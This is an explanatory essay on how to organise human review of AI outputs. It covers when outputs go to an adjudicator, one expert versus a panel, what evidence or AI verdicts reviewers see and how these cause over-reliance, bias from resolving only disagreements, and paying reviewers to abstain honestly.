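The way Cecil and Freedman selected the pool limits what one can conclude from these results. Adjudicators read almost only sections that a person or GPT-5 had already flagged, and they were told in their instructions that earlier reviewers had found errors. They saw no ordinary sections that everyone had passed, so it is unknown how many "errors" they would have found in those, or how well they would have agreed. Roughly 900 other sections entered the answer keys without adjudication, nearly all of them as correct. If some contain errors that everybody missed,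 both the people and the models did worse than the table suggests. Because the pool consists almost entirely of flagged sections, its share of errors doesn't show how often medical chatbots are wrong.

The procedure also favoured finding an error. Medical experts first gave their own opinion, then read the earlier reviewers' comments. An expert who had seen no error, or who wanted to do more research, then judged the section again, assuming the comments were correct. The experts found errors in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in another 20% afterwards, and the final label counted both. Nearly a quarter of their error verdicts therefore depended on someone else's comment being correct. Even without these verdicts, experts found an error unaided in more than 600 judgments, so the finding that first-pass reviewers miss a lot probably holds, though the exact percentages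 are less certain.

### Which outputs should go to an adjudicator

Teams usually send an output to an adjudicator when the first reviewers disagree. This takes little effort, but it lets through any error that every reviewer overlooks. In Cecil and Freedman's study, 389 sections would not have reached an adjudicator if disagreement between people had been the only trigger.

Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017) used theory and simulation to study a similar choice in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*. In some trials, a doctor at the local hospital reports suspected events, such as heart attacks, and a central assessor re-judges only those, so events the local doctor misses never reach the assessor. Suppose each of them independently misses 10% of events. The trial then records 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of events and misses 19%, whereas it would miss 10% if the central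 assessor judged every patient. The extra check removes false alarms, but Kahan and colleagues conclude that re-judging only suspected events usually increases bias. They advise against it unless the threshold for sending a case to the central assessor is extremely low.

The same reasoning applies to rejecting AI outputs as to identifying heart attacks. If a first-pass reviewer finds 21% of the errors, an adjudicator who reads only the flagged outputs can confirm at most that 21%. One way to lower the threshold for adjudication is to accept a flag from any reviewer or from a model, as Cecil and Freedman did.

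Another approach is to escalate outputs by subject. Diao, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *A locally deployed large language model for pathology-informed and nurse-reviewed communication support*, tested a small language model that drafted messages in Mandarin for bladder-cancer patients. Two specialist nurses independently decided whether each draft was usable as it stood, needed minor or major edits, or should be withheld. A doctor with the relevant specialty adjudicated if the nurses disagreed substantially or if the draft fell into a risk category the team had listed in advance. These categories included possible severe reactions to immunotherapy, complex pathology findings and treatment advice beyond what the model was meant to handle.

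| Type of draft | Drafts | Nurses disagreed | A specialist adjudicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient education | 56 | 6 | 9 |
| Explaining pathology results | 42 | 12 | 20 |
| Explaining biomarkers | 36 | 16 | 24 |
| Advice on symptoms | 54 | 14 | 25 |
| Total | 188 | 48 | 78 |

At least 30 drafts therefore went to a specialist even though the nurses agreed on them. All 16 drafts about high-risk immune reactions were sent to a specialist, including nine on which the nurses agreed. This is a sensible precaution, because two nurses with similar training can miss the same warning sign, and the model gave unsafe reassurance in five of these drafts. Eleven of the 16 needed major edits or had to be withheld.

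The effect of the precaution is harder to judge. Diao and colleagues don't report how often a specialist overturned a verdict on which the nurses had agreed. A hospital would need that number to decide whether the 30 extra reviews were worth paying for. They report that unsafe reassurance fell to zero after review, but they set this figure to zero because nurses had corrected or withheld the unsafe drafts, and no independent reader checked the corrected messages.

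*Visible AI assistant outputs in psychosocial risk management* (Çögenli, 2026) used a much weaker design. It compared five AI assistants' advice on workplace problems such as overwork and poor management. A primary rater scored 240 outputs from 1 to 3, and an outside specialist in occupational safety then rescored them without seeing the first scores. The two raters gave the same score to 153 outputs (64%). Their weighted kappas, which penalize large disagreements more than small ones, were about 0.37.

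Each conversation contained four outputs, and Çögenli sent a disagreement to adjudication only if it changed the conversation's overall category. This happened in 24 conversations, which had 61 disputed scores between them. The other 26 disagreements were not adjudicated. This is a reasonable way to reduce the adjudication work if only the overall categories matter.

The primary author settled all 61 disputes with both sets of scores and notes to hand, and no third person took part. Çögenli is the paper's only author, so the adjudicator was apparently also the primary rater, ruling on their own scores. This is a problem because if such an adjudicator always sides with themselves, the second rater has no effect on the final labels. An adjudicator with no stake in the scores may also side with the first rater every time, but then the agreement is evidence that the first rater's scores were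 sound.

The adjudicator could see which assistant had produced each output and considered how a ruling would affect the conversation's final category. Twelve of the disputed conversations came from Google's Gemini, and all twelve ended in the top category. Çögenli attributes the lower scores for these conversations to a stricter threshold. That may be right, but a reader can't tell whether a ruling was good or a rater was standing by a first impression. Asking a third specialist to judge the 61 outputs, without revealing who had given which score, would have fixed this with little extra work.

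### One accountable expert or a panel

Some practitioners would do without most of these roles. Hamel Husain (2025), in *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?*, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert in the subject as a "benevolent dictator". This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot, or the director of customer service for customer support. Others can offer opinions, but this person sets the standard and judges the outputs. Husain argues that this prevents conflicts between annotators and paralysis from too many opinions. If a single conversation seems to need five experts, he suspects the product's scope is too broad. He accepts that large organisations working across several fields or cultures may need more people, who should then measure their agreement.

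This advice comes from practice and has no measurements behind it, but it suits the work Husain has in mind. His *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) recommends spending half an hour reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change to a product. The developers want to know what is going wrong and which fix to try next. A missed error will probably turn up again in the next batch, and a second reviewer would double the reviewing time for a modest gain.

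However, using a single reviewer only prevents visible conflicts. That reviewer's slips and blind spots remain, and nobody else is there to point them out. The medical first-pass reviewers in Cecil and Freedman caught only about one error in eight, and they were the sort of people a health company might appoint as its single expert.

Kahan and colleagues show what a panel can add. Suppose each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, independently of the others, and the majority of three decides. The panel wrongly rejects a good output only if at least two reviewers do:

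3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three reviewers each make mistakes 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If all three always make the same mistakes, it stays at 10%. Real panels fall between these figures, and those whose reviewers have the same training are likely to be closer to 10%. Kahan and colleagues found little benefit in using more than three reviewers.

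When nobody knows which kind of assessor is better, they suggest using one local and two central assessors. If the local assessor has a false-alarm rate of 10% and the central ones 5%, the majority's rate is 1.2%, again assuming independence. With the rates swapped, it is 1.9%. Either way, the majority has a lower false-alarm rate than the panel's best member. An AI team unsure whether doctors or professional fact-checkers make better reviewers could use both.

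A project can use a committee for some questions and a single adjudicator for others. *Minimising source data queries to streamline endpoint adjudication* describes a trial with 2,776 participants in which a committee reviewed deaths, strokes and heart attacks, while a single study physician adjudicated operations to restore blood flow.

One person should nearly always own the criteria, because a panel can't resolve an ambiguity in them by voting on individual outputs. One reviewer is enough when the product is narrow, mistakes do little harm and someone will soon look again. A panel is worth using when errors are easy to miss and harmful if let through, or when other people will rely on the labels as an answer key. Husain's expert can then own the criteria while other people give the first verdicts.

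### Whether clear roles improve verdicts

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of role clarity on people who review AI outputs. In such an experiment, researchers would give two randomly chosen groups the same outputs and criteria, tell only one group exactly what each person may decide or change, and compare both groups' final labels with independently checked ones.

The closest research is on clinical endpoint committees, but it measures the effect of adding adjudicators, not of defining their role clearly. *Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process* examined a trial of blood-pressure treatment in 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes. Doctors at 215 sites reported a relevant event in 2,443 participants. An adjudication committee confirmed 2,077 of these (85%) and added 48 events from its own search of the records. Yet the estimated reduction in risk from the treatment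 changed only from 8% to 9%.

Adjudication can change many labels without changing which side of a comparison does better, if the errors fall equally on both sides. Kahan and colleagues calculate that a true difference of 20 percentage points between two treatments appears as 18 when assessors' false-alarm and miss rates are both 5%, and as 14 when both are 15%. By this reasoning, a team that only wants to know which of two chatbots is better may need less adjudication than one that publishes an error rate, provided reviewers make the same mistakes about both.

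Adjudicators differ from the original assessors mainly on questions that call for judgement. In the trials that *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* reviews, adjudicators agreed with the local doctors on the cause of death in 88% of cases, and on whether a bleed was major in 88%. They agreed on whether a treatment had caused a patient's complication in only 54%.

Adjudicators on a committee can still have a poorly designed role. *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process* acknowledges that adjudicators in another stroke trial couldn't directly ask the local doctors for missing information. The organisers also didn't resubmit any cases, so they couldn't check whether an adjudicator would give the same verdict twice.

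Studies of ordinary workplaces look at role clarity itself, but they measure how people feel about their work, not how well they judge. *Effects of a co-created occupational health intervention on stress* (Cedstrand, Augustsson and colleagues, 2022) compared two regions of a Swedish construction company over two years. One region introduced a programme to clarify duties and improve planning. Across the workforce, the regions did not differ on any outcome. Office and managerial staff said they understood their roles somewhat more clearly, but their stress did not improve. The region with the programme had volunteered for it and reported more stress from the start, so even the small gain is uncertain.

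In *Consequences of Team Job Demands*, people in teams with more ambiguous roles were less engaged and did less beyond their formal duties. In *Positive Influence of Role Ambiguity on JD-R Motivational Process*, however, ambiguity went with higher engagement where team leaders recognised good performance. An engaged reviewer may read more carefully, but neither study tested that.

The argument for separate roles is therefore that they would prevent specific failures, such as an adjudicator ruling on their own scores. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. Its experiment did not test how well reviewers perform, so this too is a recommendation rather than a finding. Such a record is easy to keep, and without one nobody could have noticed that the adjudicator of the workplace-advice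 scores was also one of the raters.

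## What reviewers should be shown

Cecil and Freedman showed their medical experts comments from earlier reviewers. These probably revealed some real errors, but the experts may have accepted other comments without checking them. Almost anything a team shows its reviewers can help or mislead them. The table lists the main kinds of information, with examples from the ibuprofen case.

| What the reviewer sees | Error it can prevent | Error it can cause |
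|---|---|---|
| The full context, such as the whole conversation | Accepting an answer that ignores tablets the user named earlier | Overlooking the one line that matters in a long record |
| Source evidence, such as the tablets' safety leaflet | Accepting a false claim because it sounds right | Treating an irrelevant or one-sided quotation as proof |
| A reference answer | Accepting a fluent answer on a subject the reviewer doesn't know well | Rejecting a good answer because it differs from the reference, or repeating the reference's mistake |
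| An AI system's findings, such as "no kidney warning" | Overlooking a fault | Accepting a false finding, or reading less carefully where the AI found nothing |
| An AI system's verdict or confidence | Overruling the AI when it is right | Adopting a wrong verdict without checking it |
| Other reviewers' verdicts | Letting through a fault that someone else caught | Copying, so that three verdicts contain only one person's judgement |

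### Context, evidence and reference answers

Reviewers who lack context have to guess. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff at the company Anoki check AI-generated video ads for online shops. Reviewers watch the whole 15-second ad before judging its scenes, because a closing scene that repeats the opening looks fine by itself. They also see the shop's product photos. Without these, they couldn't know that a watch buckle should be dark blue and not silver.

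The photos work like a reference answer, and an incomplete reference causes errors. Anoki also uses an AI judge to compare each ad's script with the shop's product listing. Before the judge could read the text in the listing's photos, it flagged numbers printed on the packaging as unsupported claims. On 155 ads, raters considered its decisions right 94% of the time when it could read this text and 50% when it couldn't. The raters saw both sets of decisions, which may have exaggerated the difference.

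Human reviewers may reject a correct answer because it differs from the reference answer. For example, if a reference answer about ibuprofen says only to ask a pharmacist, they may reject an answer that correctly adds that an occasional dose is usually fine. The criteria should therefore specify whether the reference is the only acceptable answer or one good example.

Reviewers may not need to see all of the source material. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, varied what AI judges saw on seven public benchmarks and found that this mattered more than which of three judges they used, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. When a system revised its answers using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the material the answers had to respect, the answers became worse. But showing the judge about a tenth of the source material gave almost all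 of the benefit. These results come from a company's tests of models, so they can only suggest that people would also do well with a few relevant passages. Somebody would still have to choose the passages, and a poor choice could mislead every reviewer at once.

### Evidence with and without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of what to show people. Online workers judged whether single sentences from Google's chatbot were factually accurate. The sentences came from answers to real users, and three trained fact-checkers had already labelled each one.

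An AI assistant had checked the same sentences. It split each one into separate claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as the assistant's confidence.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers 75.1%. The main experiment focused on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, which are the ones a team would most want people to check. On these, the assistant was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided workers was right 71.3% of the time.

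Jain and colleagues compared ten separate groups of about 72 workers each. One group had no help from the assistant, and the other nine saw different parts of its output. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the workers' accuracy in six of the groups.

| What the workers saw | All 280 sentences | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
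| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| The same, with reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear change | 84% | clearly lower |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

("No clear change" means that the difference from no help was not statistically significant. The 45% follows from the other figures in its row and the assistant's own accuracy.)

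Of the kinds of help Jain and colleagues tested, only search results with selected quotes, which they call evidence, significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences. The statistical support is modest, since the p-value was 0.023 and this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group.

Adding the reasoning and verdict had a much clearer effect. Workers' accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points when the assistant was right and fell by about 16 when it was wrong. The fall is over-reliance, which means following an assistant's wrong judgement when the reviewer would have done better alone. Because the assistant was right on only three sentences in five, the gain and the loss nearly cancelled. Someone who looked only at the overall accuracy of 69.8% would conclude that the verdict made little difference.

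Jain and colleagues suggest that evidence alone didn't do the same damage because reviewers had to draw the conclusion themselves, and the quotes may be good even when the assistant misread them. Reviewers who see a verdict can adopt it without weighing the evidence, and so repeat the assistant's mistake. The study didn't check whether the evidence was sound in each case. This also can't be the full explanation, because showing the verdict without quotes or reasoning didn't significantly lower accuracy when the assistant was wrong. A verdict may be more persuasive when an argument or a confidence score comes with it.

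Workers who saw two opposing cases did not over-rely on the assistant, but they also gained nothing from it when it was right. They had at least twice as much to read as any other group and may have ignored most of it.

Workers over-relied on the reasoning and verdict even though the display warned them in several places that the information could be misleading. In a further test, workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right, but those who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them.

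The best display depends on how often the assistant is right. If the gains and losses in the table stayed the same, workers would do better with the verdict than with evidence alone once the assistant was right on more than about 74% of sentences. A team that tests displays on a random sample of outputs may therefore choose the wrong one for the hard cases it sends to people.

Whether evidence helps also depends on the reviewers' experience. In a later round, after the workers had more practice, their unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%. Showing them evidence no longer improved it, and the full display with confidence lowered it to 70.0%.

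Explanations seem to matter less once reviewers can see both the verdict and the evidence. In the fact-checking experiment *Show me the evidence* (2026), every participant saw the claim, the evidence, and the AI's verdict and uncertainty. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the uncertainty. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the explanations didn't increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to catch persuasive but misleading explanations. Because everyone saw the verdict, the experiment didn't test whether hiding it would have been better.

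### When reviewers accept an AI's suggestions

A team may show reviewers an AI's suggestions and later use the reviewers' labels to score the same AI. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how much this inflates the score. Five annotators read each of 200 excerpts, which came from community discussions in New York about health and vaccines rather than from AI outputs, and chose from 20 themes. Some annotators worked without suggestions, and others saw themes that GPT-4 had suggested.

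Without suggestions, most annotators chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the figure was 81% to 87%, depending on the display. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Annotators who saw suggestions passed simple comprehension checks about as often as those who worked alone, so they weren't simply clicking through.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels that annotators had made with its help, although its answers were the same in both cases. The choice of labels would also change what a researcher concluded from the discussions. The theme of basing decisions on data appeared in 4 excerpts under the unaided labels and in 19 under the assisted ones.

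Agreement also rose when the themes were already highlighted on screen. The five annotators unanimously chose 38% of GPT-4's themes, up from 8% when they worked alone. A team that saw only the 38% figure might think its criteria had become clearer.

None of this proves that the assisted labels were worse. With 20 themes to remember, unassisted people may miss some that apply. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent answer key, and it would be hard to make one for such a subjective task.

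The same uncertainty affects the advertising study by Agarwaal and colleagues. Five reviewers judged 120 ads for 20 products with findings from AI judges on the screen, such as a missing adjustment wheel on a beard trimmer. Reviewers had to accept or reject each finding, and accepting one copied it into their own answer. They accepted 75% of the findings about products.

The company also tested the product judge on 120 scenes from other ads, which annotators had labeled without seeing the judge's output. The judge flagged 56 of these scenes, but only 26 of them had a defect according to the labels. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was 0.46.

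The gap between 75% and 0.46 doesn't prove that reviewers over-relied on the judge and accepted many false findings, because the two figures come from different ads. The judge flagged 70% of scenes in the review round and only 47% of the blind-labelled ones, so the first set may simply have had more defects. If the judge caught defects and raised false alarms at the same rates in both sets, about 65% of the scenes in the review round were defective and about 84% of the judge's flags there were right. In that case, reviewers who accepted 75% of the flags were, if anything, too strict. The assumption of equal rates may be wrong, but the calculation shows that the gap could arise without over-reliance.

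A better comparison comes from 60 of the ads, which two reviewers judged with the findings hidden.

| Who judged the 280 scenes | Findings on screen | Findings hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in the review round | 58% marked wrong | – |
| Reviewer who was new to the ads | – | 33% marked wrong |
| Reviewer who judged them both ways | 57% marked wrong | 19% marked wrong |

Seeing the findings clearly changed the verdicts. The reviewer who judged the ads both ways saw the findings first and judged again without them about two weeks later, so any memory of the findings should have made the difference between the two sets of verdicts smaller.

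The design can't show whether the findings helped reviewers see real defects or led them to mark good scenes as defective because the judge did. Some results favour the first explanation. With the findings hidden, the reviewer who judged the ads both ways marked 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads but 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the same reviewer's rate held fairly steady. Reviewers also rejected 153 of 187 pronunciation findings, so they didn't accept every finding the AI showed them.

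However, the two reviewers who worked without findings hardly agreed about the product (kappa was 0.17), so their verdicts do not reliably show which scenes were defective. Nobody made careful independent labels for these scenes. If the company had such labels and randomly assigned more reviewers to see the findings first or second, it could count how many of the extra marks were correct.

An AI's findings can also mislead reviewers by leaving out problems. If the company had skipped the script question wherever the AI judge found no fault, it would not have asked it in 60 of the 88 reviews in which people marked a script problem. A tool that lists possible errors, as GPT-5 did for medical answers, is useful only if reviewers keep checking the parts it hasn't listed.

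### Re-examining only the disagreements

When a team tests an AI judge against a panel, some of the disagreements between the two will be the panel's mistakes. Having an expert review every disagreement can correct these mistakes, but it favours the AI even if the expert is always right.

McCray, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of DentalMonitoring's artificial intelligence*, tested software that looks for broken braces in photos patients take at home. Three orthodontists judged each case independently. The majority decided, and the three discussed any case on which they all differed. If the software's answer differed from the panel's, an outside expert reviewed the photos and made the final decision. The expert could see both answers and knew which one came from the software.

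The software did very well against the final labels. For example, it found 98.4% of detached brackets and wrongly reported one in 0.4% of the cases without one. But McCray and colleagues don't report how often the software and the panel disagreed, or how often the expert sided with the software, so readers can't work out how much the extra step raised the scores. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the software.

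An example with 100 yes-or-no items shows how the bias arises. The AI and the panel are each right on 90 items, and their errors are independent.

- Both are right on 81 items.
- Only the AI is right on 9.
- Only the panel is right on 9.
- Both are wrong on 1, where they give the same wrong answer.

The AI and the panel agree on 82 of 100 items, so the AI scores 82% against the panel's original labels. An expert now resolves the other 18. Each time the expert sides with the AI, its score rises by one point. The score stays the same when the expert sides with the panel, because the AI had already lost that point. This review can therefore only raise the AI's measured accuracy. The item that both got wrong still counts as correct, because nobody looks at it again.

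Suppose an expert settles the 18 items on which the AI and the panel disagree. An expert who is always right sides with the AI on 9 of them and gives it a score of 91%, close to its true 90%. An expert who leans towards the AI might side with it on 14. The AI then scores 96% and the panel 86%, although the two were equally accurate.

Shared errors inflate the AI's score further. If the AI and the panel are both wrong on 5 items instead of 1, they agree on 90, and even a perfect expert gives the AI 95%. Shared errors are likely when the model learned from labels made by the same kind of reviewers as those on the panel.

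The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has warned for years against this practice, which it calls discrepant resolution. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies not to calculate accuracy from labels revised in this way, even if the method used to resolve the disagreements is the best available. The guidance is not binding, and McCray and colleagues used data that the company had compiled for an FDA submission. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, which examined laboratory testing, found that the practice usually makes a test look better than it is.

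The remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements as well. Suppose there are 10,000 items with the same error rates as in the first example. The AI and the panel agree on 8,200, of which 100 are shared errors. An expert who rechecks 820 of the agreements should find about 10 errors, which suggests about 100 in total. The expert also resolves the 1,800 disagreements and finds the AI right on 900. The AI's estimated accuracy is then (8,100 + 900) / 10,000, or 90%, which matches its true accuracy.

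An expert can settle disagreements only if they are reliable and impartial. The expert should judge each item before seeing any answers. If the expert needs the answers afterwards, the team can label them A and B in random order. The team should also mix in items on which there was agreement, or the expert will know that every item has been disputed.

### An order of disclosure

Teams can hide advice from reviewers at first and show it later. The following order is a recommendation, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

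1. Show the reviewer the output, the criteria, the full context and the source evidence.
2. Ask for a verdict of accept, reject or abstain, with a short reason, and lock it.
3. Show the AI's findings and verdict, and the reasons that other reviewers gave.
4. Let the reviewer record a second verdict, and say what changed their mind. Keep both.

An AI system can search for the evidence in the first step, as long as reviewers aren't shown its conclusion. A reference answer also belongs in this step if the owner of the criteria has approved it. If a model wrote the reference answer and nobody has checked it, it counts as advice, and reviewers shouldn't see it until the third step.

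Some evidence supports asking reviewers for a verdict first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. An early verdict also keeps reviewers independent of each other, which a majority vote depends on. Anoki's reviewers never see how their colleagues voted. When its listeners were split over which computer voices to use, the company asked another person to decide without seeing the earlier votes. Reviewers can still exchange reasons after their first verdicts are recorded.

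The first verdict can be used to measure how well reviewers agree and how accurate the AI adviser is, because neither the adviser nor a colleague has influenced it. The second verdict may be a better basis for deciding whether to release the output, since the reviewer has seen more. If many reviewers change their minds, an adjudicator should check a sample of the changes to find out whether the advice is correcting mistakes or causing them.

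Collecting two verdicts takes longer. Even with a single verdict, the median advertising review took 4.1 minutes with findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without. A team that can't collect two verdicts for every output could do so for a random tenth, which would be enough to notice if the advice started to mislead people.

In one small test, Agarwaal and colleagues kept the labels listeners gave before and after seeing an AI judge's output. The listeners marked mispronounced words in 208 lines of narration, first from the audio alone and then with the script and the judge's output. They found 43 faulty lines the first time and 54 the second. The judge had caught 28 of the 43 (65%) and 44 of the 54 (81%), so it scored much higher against the labels made after listeners had seen its output. Because the listeners saw the script and the judge's output together, it is impossible to tell which one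 changed their labels. If they had seen the script in the first step, any later change would have come from the judge's output or from listening again.

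## Whether letting reviewers abstain makes their judgements more reliable

A reviewer sometimes can't give a sound verdict, even with the full context and good evidence. A team can require a verdict anyway, which is called forced choice, or let the reviewer abstain. Abstaining should improve the remaining verdicts, because fewer of them are guesses. But reviewers can also abstain to avoid hard work, and every abstention leaves an output for someone else to judge.

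### Three reasons to abstain

In the ibuprofen case, one reviewer abstained because the user hadn't named the tablets. Other reviewers might abstain on the same answer for different reasons.

| Reason | Example | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer lacks the expertise | They don't know how ibuprofen interacts with blood pressure tablets | Give the output to a pharmacist |
| The evidence is insufficient | The user never named the tablets, so a pharmacist couldn't tell either | Look for the missing information; if there is none, ask the owner of the criteria how to treat such answers |
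| The reviewer has a conflict of interest | They helped to write the chatbot's advice on painkillers | Give the output to someone else, and send this reviewer no more answers about painkillers |

If the form has only an "unsure" button, the team can't tell whether a reviewer abstained because of missing expertise, missing evidence or a conflict of interest. Suppose reviewers abstain on 30 of 100 outputs. If they lacked expertise, a better-qualified reviewer can judge all 30. If the evidence was missing, that reviewer will have to abstain too, and the team will have paid for a second review without getting a verdict. A reviewer with a conflict of interest may not press the button, because they may feel sure of their verdict.

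A short list of reasons for abstaining, with room for a comment, would fix most of this. The team can ask about conflicts of interest before the reviewer opens the output. It should also check some of the reasons, since a reviewer who ticks "insufficient evidence" may actually lack the expertise. If information is missing because the chatbot didn't ask which tablets they were when it should have, the right verdict is a rejection.

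### Accuracy and coverage

Suppose a reviewer is 95% accurate on 70 outputs and can only guess on the other 30. Coverage is the share of outputs the reviewer accepts or rejects.

| What the reviewer does | Verdicts | Correct verdicts (expected) | Accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges everything | 100 | 66.5 + 15 = 81.5 | 81.5% | 100% |
| Abstains on the 30 hard outputs | 70 | 66.5 | 95% | 70% |
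| Also skips 20 easy outputs | 50 | 47.5 | 95% | 50% |

When the reviewer abstains on the 30 hard outputs out of 100, measured accuracy rises by 13.5 points, from 81.5% to 95%, because it now covers only the other 70. The reviewer knows no more than before, and the team has lost 15 correct guesses along with 15 wrong ones. The team benefits only if it does something useful with the 30 outputs. If an adjudicator who is right 90% of the time labels them, the team ends up with 66.5 + 27 = 93.5 correct labels out of 100.

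A reviewer who also skips easy outputs still has 95% accuracy, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. The adjudicator now has to judge 50 outputs instead of 30, and the team pays more for slightly fewer correct labels (92.5). To detect this, the team needs to check coverage and whether the reviewer abstains on outputs that colleagues found easy.

Abstentions can also distort the score of the system under review. Suppose reviewers judge 70 clear outputs correctly and abstain on 30 hard ones. If 63 of the clear outputs and 15 of the hard ones are acceptable, the system's true acceptance rate is 78%, but a team that counts only the outputs with a verdict will report 90%.

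How sure a reviewer should be before giving a verdict depends on the cost of a wrong label and the cost of asking an expert. If a wrong label does $20 of damage and an expert can settle the output correctly for $5, a reviewer with confidence p should give a verdict when (1 − p) × $20 is less than $5, that is, when p is above 75%. The threshold rises if the expert is cheaper or a wrong label does more damage.

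The example assumes the reviewer would do no better than chance on the hard outputs. If the reviewer would have judged 70% of them correctly, abstaining loses 21 correct verdicts to avoid 9 wrong ones. Reviewers may also misjudge which outputs they would get wrong.

### Paying people to abstain honestly

Workers on online marketplaces usually earn a fixed amount for each task they complete, so they gain by answering questions they know nothing about. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, devised a payment rule that makes it worth their while to skip those questions. Applied to reviewing, it would work like this:

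1. The team mixes test outputs, whose correct verdicts it already knows, in with the others. Reviewers can't tell which they are.
2. It chooses a threshold T, the confidence above which it wants a verdict.
3. Each reviewer's bonus starts at the maximum bonus multiplied by T once for every test output.
4. For each test output, a correct verdict multiplies the bonus by 1/T, an abstention multiplies it by 1 and a wrong verdict multiplies it by 0.

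With T at 0.75, three test outputs and a maximum of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 80 × 0.75³ = 33.75 cents. It rises to 45 cents after one correct verdict, 60 after two and 80 after three, but a single wrong verdict reduces it to zero.

A reviewer who is right with probability p multiplies the expected bonus by

p × (1/T) + (1 − p) × 0 = p/T

An abstention leaves the expected bonus unchanged, so giving a verdict raises it only if p is greater than T. With T at 0.75, a coin toss multiplies the expected bonus by 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, which cuts it by a third. A verdict with 95% confidence multiplies it by 1.27, so a reviewer who skips an easy output forgoes that increase.

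Shah and Zhou illustrate the rule with T at one half, where the bonus doubles with each correct answer. That value would be useless for accept-or-reject verdicts, because a random guess is right half the time and so wouldn't lower a reviewer's average bonus. In their experiments, T was two thirds for a yes-or-no question about photographs and one third for copying out blurry text, where a blind guess almost never succeeds.

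Shah and Zhou prove that no rule milder than losing the whole payment over one mistake can satisfy two conditions. The first is that people must maximize their expected payment by answering when their confidence is above T and skipping when it is below, which means that answering and skipping have the same expected payment at a confidence of exactly T. The second is that someone who gets every attempted test question wrong must receive the minimum payment, here taken to be zero.

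Under the second condition, someone who gets one test question wrong and skips the rest is paid nothing. If they had answered one more question with confidence T, their expected payment would also have to be zero. Payments can't be negative, so they must get nothing even if that second answer is right. The same argument applies to a third question, a fourth and so on, so anyone who gets a test question wrong is paid nothing, however many others they get right.

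Another rule adds up the rewards instead of multiplying them. For each of three test questions, it pays a third of the maximum for a correct answer, T times that amount for a skip and nothing for an error. Honest skipping is still the best policy, but careless people earn more. Someone who tosses a coin on every question can expect 40 cents of the maximum 80 under the adding rule, compared with 10 cents under the multiplying rule.

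However, someone who skips everything keeps the initial 33.75 cents for almost no work. Shah and Zhou show that a team can't realistically prevent this, because a rule that pays nothing for skipping everything no longer gives people the right incentives. They assume that workers want to maximize their pay from the task, but a worker who wants to maximize pay per minute may well skip everything and move on.

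The rule has other limits for reviewers of AI outputs. An abstention leaves the bonus unchanged whether the reviewer weighed the evidence or just avoided the work, so reviewers earn nothing extra for recognising that the evidence is insufficient. A hospital could hardly take away all of a pharmacist's pay over one mistake, although it could put a small bonus at risk. A reviewer who dislikes risk will also abstain even when their confidence is somewhat above T.

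### What happened when workers could skip

Shah and Zhou tried the rule in nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2013. The tasks included recognising bridges, flags and dog breeds, and transcribing number plates and speech. For each task, 35 workers used the ordinary form and earned a fixed amount for each correct test answer. Another 35 could choose "I'm not sure" under the multiplying rule. A third group of 35 could also say how sure they were of each answer, under a version of the rule with several confidence levels. In total, there were 945 combinations of worker and task.

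Workers who could skip questions made far fewer errors on the ones they attempted, and on most tasks they cost no more. Fewer errors would be expected if they skipped the hard questions, and skipping also leaves fewer votes per question, so the accuracy of the majority answer is a better test. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou repeatedly drew between 3 and 11 workers at random and took the majority answer to each question. The final labels usually contained fewer errors when workers could skip, and in many cases the error rate was at most half as high.

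But the option to skip and the payment rule changed at the same time. Workers who know that one error will cost them their bonus may take more care over every answer, with or without an "I'm not sure" button. The results support the combination but don't show what the button would do alone. Shah and Zhou also call the experiments preliminary. They doubt that people who spend a few minutes on a task for small sums fully understand the rule, and they don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much.

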